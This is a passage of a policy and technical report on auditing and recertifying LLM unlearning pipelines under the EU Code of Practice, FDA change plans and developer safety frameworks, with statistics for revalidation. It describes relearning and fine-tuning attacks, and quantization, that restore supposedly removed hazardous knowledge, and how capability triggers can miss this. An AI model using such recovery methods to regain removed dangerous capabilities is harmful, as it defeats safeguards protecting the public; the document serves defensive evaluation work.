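The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that would go through an unlearning pipeline. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models. A developer that signs up assesses the risks of each such model and sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office.

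Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets the developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison for each type of risk, and three conditions apply:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks for that risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise it.
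- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk.

Signatories to the Code of Practice normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives only two exceptions, which apply when the model is similarly safe or when the signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a similarly safe model also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

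The benchmark condition is the weak point for unlearning. A light benchmark measures residual knowledge, which shallow unlearning can greatly reduce, as it did in Rathi and Radford's RMU model. A larger model with shallow unlearning could therefore score below the reference and still relearn the material much faster.

The condition on known differences is more useful. Zhuang and colleagues showed that standard unlearning methods can badly damage mixture-of-experts models, so a developer that moves to this architecture could hardly claim to expect no problems. But the condition would not catch a failure that nobody has studied.

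The reference model must already comply with the Code. If the AI Office takes this to mean that the reference model must have completed its own full assessment, a developer can't extend the exemption through a series of small changes. FDA's rules for tablets also prevent this.

Another EU threshold depends on compute. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that undoes unlearning needs far less. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, a third is about 333 billion, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million to attack their filtered models.

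### Plans that FDA reviews in advance

FDA has done the most to let makers agree with it on changes to AI before making them. Its predetermined change control plan applies the drug makers' idea of an agreed protocol to medical devices that use AI. FDA announced the final guidance in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

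A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications the maker intends to make, a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and procedure for releasing an update. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make each planned change without a new submission.

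One of FDA's examples is software that monitors patients and raises an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its maker might plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. The maker can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

This is the closest existing precedent for an unlearning certificate that extends to future models, mainly because an outside body reviews the tests before the developer sees any results. But the monitoring software has the same task after every update, and hospital records show whether the patient became unstable, so the maker can keep the same pass marks. An unlearning plan would have to set its pass marks for relearning cost relative to a reference model, because those marks depend on model size.

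### How developers moved away from compute thresholds

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. The first versions tied testing to effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithm counts as a fourfold increase.

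In September 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a similar promise from OpenAI to evaluate at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these compute intervals would lead to six evaluations at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

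A fourfold or sixfold increase in compute is too wide an interval between evaluations for unlearning. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters, with training text scaled in proportion, multiplies compute by about 3.4, which would not have triggered a new evaluation at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Yet in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the same unlearning recipe removed less at the larger size.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a rule that suits unlearning much better. It put a model in a higher risk class if it had a dangerous capability or could gain one through further work costing less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic reasoned that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for that amount, so the class should reflect the model's underlying knowledge. By the same logic, unlearning would count only if it survived an attack of that size. For a model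 trained on a trillion tokens, 1% is roughly 10 billion tokens, more than 30 times the amount that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted.

Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one domain, the company did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that its first policy required, because its methods couldn't confidently predict what a model would be able to do at that scale. An auditor who extrapolates unlearning results to larger models has the same problem and less data to work with.

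Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the fourfold threshold. It also required a full assessment once a model had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which the company measured in calendar time because it had no better method. The officer in charge of the policy could ask for an assessment at any time, but otherwise a model below these thresholds needed no further testing.

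Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, not with each release. Between reports, it analyses a new public model separately only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It can assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

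The new approach covers every public model, including those below the old compute threshold. However, it relies on the company's own judgement instead of a number that outsiders could in principle check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but points out that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a certificate that refers to a developer's framework would have to name the version.

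OpenAI dropped its compute interval earlier. In 2023, it had explained that it avoided the word "scaling" in its policy's name because better algorithms can raise a model's capabilities without much more compute. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

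That last trigger suits unlearning because anyone with the weights can try to make the model relearn a removed subject.

A footnote in the same framework covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has found to be below its "High" capability threshold. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. (Distilling trains a new model to imitate an existing one, and quantizing stores the weights with fewer digits.) The rule is reasonable if the original model never had the capability, but it would cause trouble if that model scored low only because of unlearning, since models derived from it may score higher.

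Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can restore unlearned knowledge. With unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly erased the changes. A developer that followed the footnote might not test the quantized model, because it had no further training and no apparent gain in capability.

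OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company follows the EU Code. OpenAI updates a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, it also considers updating the reports for its most capable models. It can skip this six-monthly update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

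The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped fixed evaluation intervals. It called for regular evaluations of the company's most powerful models, and for evaluating any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

More recently, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI is still writing the framework for this. Such a rule would apply to every large run regardless of the model's scores, which is closer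 to what an unlearning auditor needs.

### Evidence that developers carried over

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little additional stress-testing. Whether this is safe depends on the safeguard. A filter on users' messages is separate from the model and may work much the same way with the next one, although users may find new ways around it. Unlearning changes the model itself, so developers can reuse only the procedure on a new model.

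OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a rare documented case of a developer reusing a method for removing hazardous knowledge. According to their model card, OpenAI screened the pretraining text for hazardous biology with filters it had built for its 2024 model GPT-4o. The card gives no error rate for these filters on the new text, though Rathi and Radford's results on label errors suggest that the error rate matters.

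OpenAI did test the finished product by fine-tuning the larger of the two models, which has about 117 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" threshold. An auditor would learn more from this test than from repeating the filter's old accuracy test, because it measures what an attacker could achieve with the new model. But it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, so it is weak evidence for using the same filter a third time.

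In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to classify content. It did not repeat the worst-case test, reasoning that the earlier result still applied because the additional training had included no new data on biology or cybersecurity.

This is one of the few published cases in which a developer justified reusing evidence by pointing to the training data. The argument is fairly strong for a filtered model, because training on unrelated text can't restore knowledge the model never had. It would be much weaker for an unlearned model, because training on unrelated instructions undid much of the unlearning in Klochkov's experiment.

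Anthropic has used an earlier model as a fixed point of comparison. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5 in capability. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Comparing models with a fixed one limits the drift that would result from comparing each model only with the one before. However, deciding whether a model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 also takes judgement.

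New evidence can also change a developer's assessment of a single model within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then still in development, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It strengthened its safeguards, as the framework intends when measured capability rises, by extending monitoring from some training runs and internal uses to every use of Astra with tools. After further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the "Critical" threshold.

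### Changes that the triggers miss

The current rules and policies differ most in how they treat a change of architecture or training data.

| Rule or policy | What calls for new evidence | Regular schedule | Architecture or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | None for reassessment | Software architecture is an example |
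| EU Code, "similarly safe" models | A new risk scenario, higher benchmark scores or a known difference that raises risk | Six-month check, with exceptions | Architecture is on the list of differences |
| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the agreed plan | None for resubmission | The plan covers the data and methods for each change |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model judged significantly more capable | Report every three to six months | Not a separate trigger |
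| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 frameworks | A plausible new capability threshold or a material change in risk | Six-month check, with exceptions | Not a separate trigger |

Suppose a developer has a certified pipeline for a dense model, then trains a mixture-of-experts model on a more multilingual corpus, with about the same effective compute and benchmark scores. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the new model might have needed no full assessment for up to six months. Under the current policy, it would appear in the next Risk Report, perhaps grouped with its predecessor. OpenAI would run its automated capability tests before release, as it does for every frontier model. Only the Code expressly requires the developer to consider the new architecture, and neither the Code nor the company frameworks call for checking whether the old forget set covers the new languages.

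Capability triggers make sense for their original purpose, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon is safe in that respect, whatever its architecture. With unlearning, though, the developer measures capability after trying to remove it. If the pipeline hides the knowledge without destroying it, the new model's biology score stays low, and the trigger that ought to cause someone to test the pipeline never applies.

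Developers could avoid this by applying the trigger to the model before unlearning, or by testing the unlearned model after trying to restore the removed knowledge. Their frameworks already include a similar step for refusals. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on models without safety mechanisms that could obscure a capability, and OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI also fine-tunes the model during testing if it plans to release the weights. It is not clear from these rules whether either company would also undo unlearning before testing.

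### No certificate for unlearning yet

No regulator or standards body appears to certify that a model has lost a particular body of knowledge, or that a pipeline reliably removes it. This is based on the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a smaller private scheme could exist. A conformity assessment under the Act covers a whole high-risk system, and under the Code, the developer writes a report. The FDA reviews a device and any plan the maker submits for changing it.

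The certificates AI developers hold concern how they run their organisations. OpenAI lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and outside audits of its security controls. Its approach to risk also draws on ISO 42001, which covers AI management. An auditor can check compliance with these standards without measuring what information any model retains.

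Anthropic's current policy comes somewhat closer to auditing a process. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer does not judge whether the company's conclusions about its models are correct. An equivalent review of unlearning could confirm that the developer had followed the certified pipeline on a new model, but not that the pipeline had worked.

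## How to test a changed model

A revalidation test has to show that the pipeline still meets the certificate's standard on the new model. The auditor may want to show this only for the model the developer is about to release, or for the pipeline on all models of that kind. Testing the released model on more questions gives better evidence about that model, but the auditor needs more runs of the pipeline to get better evidence about the pipeline itself.

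### Repeating every measure

Unlearning can look successful on direct questions but fail after the model is retrained. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to chance, but rose to 54.6% in Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

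The score before retraining can also rank two models wrongly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on text with medical documents filtered out. To suppress medical knowledge further, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 steps. One version used the same optimiser running averages for the ascent steps and the ordinary training steps, and another kept separate averages for each. At 113 million parameters, before fine-tuning, the shared version's loss on medical articles was 10.99 higher than an unfiltered model's, while the separate version's was only 0.47 higher. Yet both needed about 1.6 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

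How much training a model needs to relearn removed knowledge depends on what counts as recovery. At 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as a token-filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. But by the end of a longer attack, the suppressed and token-filtered models did about equally well on medical exam questions.

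The repeat test should use every measure behind the certificate, with the same definition of recovery. This matters most for a larger model, because Krishnan and colleagues found that the results of different tests diverged as model size increased. Requiring a pass on every measure makes a sound model more likely to fail, without making a bad model more likely to pass. If a sound model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% would require about a 96% chance on each test, and therefore more questions.

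### Checking the questions and probes

An auditor should first run the test on the new model before unlearning, to check that it detects the knowledge when it is present. Small models can score near chance on multiple-choice questions even when they have learned something about the subject, so Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability their models gave to the correct answer. Questions that were hard for the old model may be too easy for a larger one, and they won't cover anything that only the new model has learned.

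New questions can also test whether forgetting extends beyond the forget set. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generates substitute text related to the forget set and scores the unlearned model on both. An auditor can reuse the substitute text across repeated runs because it doesn't depend on the unlearned model, but has to generate it again if the forget set changes.

The auditor has to train new probes, the small classifiers that detect knowledge in a model's activations, because another model's activations have a different meaning and often a different length. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the forget set remains in the activations. Across several model families of up to 7 billion parameters, this estimate rose with the success of attacks on the unlearned model. It could give an early warning with little compute,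 though someone would need to check the relationship again on larger models. A high estimate is a good reason to fail a model, but a low one is a poor reason to pass it, because Rosati and colleagues showed that a model with no information left can still relearn quickly.

An auditor usually has the original model, which an outside attacker may lack. Xiao and colleagues used it to fine-tune unlearned models until their activations on 80% of the removed facts resembled the original's. On a model unlearned with gradient ascent, this raised the score on the other 20% from 25.2% to 58.6%, about the original level. On a model from one of the more robust unlearning methods, the attack recovered slightly less cybersecurity knowledge than ordinary retraining but slightly more biology knowledge, so it is worth running both.

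### Retuning the retraining attack

A retraining attack with weak settings makes unlearning look more durable than it is. In Rathi and Radford's attacks on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the learning rates that worked best were 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.0005, with no trend to extrapolate. An auditor who reused the 521-million-parameter model's rate on the 1.03-billion-parameter model would have attacked it at less than a third of the best rate. Rathi and Radford tried no rate above 0.001, so a higher one might have worked better on the two models where 0.001 was best.

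The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how strong an attack is. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their main models with Muon and found that an attacker using the more common AdamW recovered the knowledge more slowly. If a developer changes optimisers between model generations, an attack copied from the old certificate could become weaker without anyone noticing.

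*TamperBench* (2026) suggests that defences are often tested with weak attacks. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. *TamperBench* addresses this by searching for attack settings separately for each model. As with the developer's own search for settings, the auditor should fix the size of this search in advance and score the strongest attack on questions not used in the search.

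The format of the retraining data can also change the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared a model unlearned on multiple-choice questions with one unlearned on full documents, and found that relearning varied considerably with the format of the task. According to the paper, fine-tuning may also teach the model the answers, in which case recovery does not show that any knowledge remained. Asking only about facts missing from the retraining data, as Deeb and Roger did, largely avoids this problem.

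### Fixed and proportional budgets

The auditor also has to decide how much retraining the model should withstand. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the limit were 10% correct answers, it would pass at 200 steps and fail at 600.

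A budget can be a fixed number of tokens or a share of the tokens used in pretraining. The table applies both kinds of budget to Glarou and Jaggi's models, which had about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. The columns for RMU and for suppression during pretraining show how many medical tokens are needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss, with the number per million pretraining tokens in brackets.

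| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | RMU | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 170,000 (75) | 390,000 (173) |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 170,000 (38) | 470,000 (105) |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 160,000 (15) | 1,580,000 (152) |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 150,000 (7) | 2,090,000 (101) |

Suppose that a model must withstand 500,000 tokens. Suppression then fails at the smallest size and passes at the largest. If the model must instead withstand 120 tokens per million of pretraining, suppression passes at the smallest size and fails at the largest. (Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting on the largest model, which may have lowered its figure.)

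Rathi and Radford found that RMU weakens with model size, but they used fixed settings. Glarou and Jaggi retuned RMU for each model, using a retain weight of 125 for the smallest and 1 for the largest. The fixed-token cost barely changed, but the cost as a share of pretraining still fell tenfold. Poor tuning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline, although the two experiments aren't identical because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to filtered models.

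The right attack budget depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker with a limited collection of documents has the same number of tokens whatever the model's size, whereas one with limited computing power can process fewer tokens on a larger model. Expressing the budget as a share of pretraining compute is most useful for judging whether attacking the model takes much less compute than training a new one.

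The certificate should therefore state which attacker it assumes and record the whole relearning curve, so that a later auditor can apply another budget. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) summarises the curve by rescaling each measurement:

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_0}$$

Here p₀ is the probability of the forgotten answer immediately after unlearning, p_t is its probability after t steps of retraining, and p_orig is its probability in the original model. A y of 0 means no recovery and a y of 1 means full recovery. Averaging y over the curve gives one number.

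Comparing unlearning methods usually takes less testing than this. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model five passes over 50 documents, with a limit of 500 steps, and claims only to rank the models at that budget. Such a test can help a developer choose a method, but it can't show that the chosen model is safe to release. An auditor also can't easily take a budget from the literature, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the attacks in earlier papers used different models, data, batch sizes and settings.

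### Reference models

The ideal reference is a model retrained without the target data, but retraining takes little compute only for facts taught by fine-tuning. For example, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, needed about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

Even a model retrained without the deleted data is a difficult target to match consistently. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model originally learned its data. A recipe that matches the retrained model after one training history may therefore fail to match it after another.

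Developers can use cheaper references, but each has a bias:

- **The chance score** is often too strict. In Klochkov's experiment, even the model trained without the news articles scored 33.1 on questions about them.
- **A smaller filtered model** is also too strict if larger models relearn faster. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1.03 billion. Using the smaller model as the reference would demand 30% more resistance than a filtered model of the right size has.
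- **A filtered model of the same size** depends on the filter. At the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, and a reference trained on those would be too lenient. They chose a cut-off that caught 99%, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. A model that has lost so much neighbouring material may relearn medicine unusually slowly.
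- **Invented facts** need no second model. An auditor could teach the unlearned model some invented facts and compare how fast it learns them with how fast it relearns the removed ones. This may be too strict, because real facts fit with what the model already knows and are probably easier to learn even for a model that never had them.

If a developer can train reference models only at small sizes, the ratio of the tokens needed to relearn in the unlearned model to those needed in the reference model may extrapolate better than either number. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, relearning took between 1.34 and 1.47 times as many tokens after RMU as after filtering alone at every size. For suppression during pretraining, the ratio went from 3 to 20, so a developer would have to check whether it is stable for each method.

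### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose that an auditor asks 300 independent questions and the model reveals the target knowledge on none of them. The highest leak rate p still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives p ≈ 1%. That bound applies to this model and this kind of question. It is weaker if the questions overlap. If the 300 questions are ten wordings of each of 30 facts, and the wordings of a fact always succeed or fail together, there are really only 30 independent results and the bound rises to 9.5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the set is worth about 55 independent questions and the bound is 5.3%.

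Evidence about the pipeline accumulates much more slowly, because each run counts as one pass or fail however many questions the auditor asks. Three full runs, like the drug makers' three batches, are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% even if none of them fails.

Scores carry more information than passes and fails. Suppose three runs on one model give scores of 26%, 27% and 28% on a test with a maximum passing score of 35%. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the next run should score below about 30.4% with 95% confidence. But three runs are too few to check that assumption, and the calculation applies only to further runs on the same model.

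The table gives published standard deviations across repeated runs, on scores from 0 to 1. *BLADE* (2026) repeated eight methods five times on TOFU, and *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) made three runs on each of two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

| Study | Model | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Forgetting, by word overlap | 0.004 (RMU) to 0.142 (their method) |
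| *BLADE* | 3 billion parameters | Forgetting and utility combined, graded by a language model | 0.002 to 0.109 |
| *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* | LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B | Remaining word overlap | 0.000 to 0.005 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | Llama 3.2 3B | Gain on the overall unlearning score | 0.003 |
| Same study | Llama 3.2 3B | Gain in resistance to relearning | 0.032 |

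Di Gennaro and colleagues' method varied most in their comparison, perhaps because its stopping rule uses only 8 to 16 passages. In the last two rows, the same change to one method improved both measures by about 0.1. But the relearning gain varied ten times as much between runs as the direct-question gain, so estimating it equally precisely would take roughly a hundred times as many runs. An auditor who chooses the number of runs based on direct-question scores will have far too few for the relearning measure.

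Small published spreads can also mislead. The three runs on each diffusion model all started from the same trained model, so they don't show how results would vary if the developer trained that model again. Lanyon and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by training an image classifier 75 times and unlearning from each copy ten times. For one method, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images was 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average is

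$$\frac{1}{I}\left(38.6 + \frac{22.9}{J}\right)$$

Three unlearning runs on one model give a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, and thirty runs reduce it only to 6.3, while one run on each of three models gives 4.5. Another method was deterministic, so repeated runs on one model gave identical results, but its results varied between trained models with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

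A developer releasing one model needs to know only how that model behaves. If the certificate also covers the next version, the variation between trained models is part of the risk, and for a large language model it is too expensive to measure directly. Longer unlearning may increase this variation, since *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* found that the spread across four random seeds grew with the number of unlearning steps.

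### Non-inferiority tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether two models differ. This favors a developer who wants to pass, because a small enough test will nearly always find no significant difference. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the new model is worse than the reference by at least a stated margin δ, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. The same logic would suit the comparability studies that drug makers run after a process change.

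For residual knowledge, let p_new be the unlearned model's accuracy on the removed subject and p_ref the reference model's, each on n questions. The new model passes if

$$(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{ref}}) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}}) + p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{n}} < \delta$$

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the new model scores 29% and the reference 26% on 1,000 questions, the upper end is 6.3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the model would fail even though the measured difference is 3 points.

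If both models have a true accuracy of 25%, a test needs about 930 questions to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 2,600 with a margin of 3. Xiao and colleagues' retraining test on cybersecurity had about 41 held-out questions, so by the same calculation its margin could be no smaller than 24 points. Their score varies less than a count of right answers because it averages the probability of the correct answer, but about 41 questions are still too few for a useful margin.

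*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) recommends paired intervals when two models answer the same questions. Pairing narrows the interval if the models tend to get the same questions right, but it helps less when both are guessing.

The auditor and developer have to agree on the margin before the test. They can base it on the effect of removal. If an unfiltered model scores 57% and a filtered one 27%, removal lowers the score by 30 points, and a model within a 3-point margin of the filtered one keeps at least 90% of that reduction. The choice of 90% is a judgement about harm. The margin also has to allow for the spread between runs. With one run per model and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a sound pipeline would often miss a 3-point margin by chance.

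The number of tokens an attack needs for relearning is better compared as a ratio than as a difference. Suppose the test must show that relearning takes at least 80% as many tokens on the new model as on the reference, and that repeated attacks on the same model vary by about 20%. With three attacks per model, the new model's measured token count would have to be 13% higher than the reference's to pass. With ten attacks per model, it could be 7% lower and still pass.

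Retained utility needs its own margin in the opposite direction. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' results on news articles, gradient ascent reduced the scores on both the removed and the retained articles to zero. It would still pass any one-sided test of forgetting, because its score on the removed articles was far below the retrained model's.

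## Which changes should trigger revalidation

Running all of these tests takes substantial time and computing power, so a developer will want to know when it can skip some of them. Several rules are possible, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the pipeline's past results on other models.

### Competing rules

The simplest rule is to revalidate in full for every new model, and the best argument for it is that nobody can yet reliably predict which changes are harmless. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, comes close to this rule. It advises developers to treat any modification as a new model, even if the architecture stays the same, because routine retraining or tuning can change an algorithm's behaviour significantly. It calls for repeating the original measurements but not for rebuilding the whole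 evaluation. Full revalidation of an unlearning pipeline would also require a new search for settings, repeated runs and a new reference model. Doing this for every small fine-tune would take far more resources than the fine-tune itself, and developers might put off useful updates to avoid it.

Drug regulators sort changes into classes and ask for different evidence in each. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a general reason to do something similar with AI. It treats the argument from a test score to a practical claim as a chain of separate inferences, each with its own evidence, so a material change to the system requires rechecking only the inferences it affects. For example, rounding a model's weights affects whether the model can still answer questions about the subject to be forgotten, but not whether the forget set covers the right subject. This approach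 concentrates testing where the risk is, but it depends on knowing which inferences a change affects, and that knowledge is limited for unlearning.

Reynolds also warns that two sound inferences don't automatically combine into a third. For example, a pipeline that works on a large dense model and on a small mixture-of-experts model may still fail on a large mixture-of-experts model.

Another option is to agree on the tests before the change, as in the FDA's change control plans. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a safety case template for systems that keep changing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In this template, the developer claims that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update and supports the claim with a formal change-control procedure, a comparison with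 the previous version, safety indicators tracked over time against preset limits, and a record of who approved the revalidation.

Settling the tests early keeps the developer from choosing favourable ones later, but only for changes that both sides foresaw. The template's comparison step is weak because it requires only that there be no statistically significant decline. Another template in the same paper uses a non-inferiority margin, which would be better here too.

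The last rule is to test every finished model, regardless of the procedure's record. Such tests give direct evidence of what a user can get out of the model, while a few earlier successes are weak evidence about the next run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that help to improve their successors, recommends evaluating each update in the configuration that people will use, independently of the scores the developer used to select it. This independence matters for unlearning because developers typically keep the best of many runs. But a finished model can pass because the test is weak, as Deeb and Roger showed, and the pipeline's history is often the best guide to which weaknesses to look for.

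A combination seems better than any one of these. The auditor would test every finished model in the form the developer will release, even if an earlier version was certified. The class of change would determine how much else the developer has to redo, such as searching for new settings, rebuilding the forget set, repeating runs or training a new reference model. The old certificate could therefore still save development work. For changes that both sides expect, a protocol would set these requirements in advance.

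### Lower numerical precision

Quantization shows why the final test has to use the released form of the model. It involves no training and no new data, and developers do it routinely to save memory. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, describe the basic operation as rounding every weight in a block to the nearest multiple of a step

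$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 1, the step is 1/7 at 4 bits and 1/127 at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is therefore 18 times finer, which helps to explain why it leaves unlearning close to its full-precision state.

After rounding to 4 bits, however, the unlearned 7-billion-parameter models kept about 54% of the original model's knowledge on a benchmark of BBC news articles, compared with about 13% at full precision. The table gives scores for answering questions about the removed articles. Its unlearned model was produced by gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set.

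| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Unlearned | 27.1 | 50.9 |

Rounding lowered the original model's score by 9.5 points, so comparing the rounded unlearned model with the full-precision original would make the unlearning look more effective than it was. At 4 bits, the original and retrained models differ by 18.4 points, and unlearning closed only 3.5 points of that gap.

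In their experiments for *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that unlearning changed individual weights by amounts 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between the values allowed by NF4, a common 4-bit format. They conclude that rounding to NF4 erases these changes.

Their own results are less uniform. Gradient ascent cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the WMDP biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and rounding raised it only to 31.0%. After SimNPO on the cybersecurity questions, rounding raised accuracy by 0.7 points on the Llama model but by 13.3 points on Qwen-3-8B, half of what unlearning had removed.

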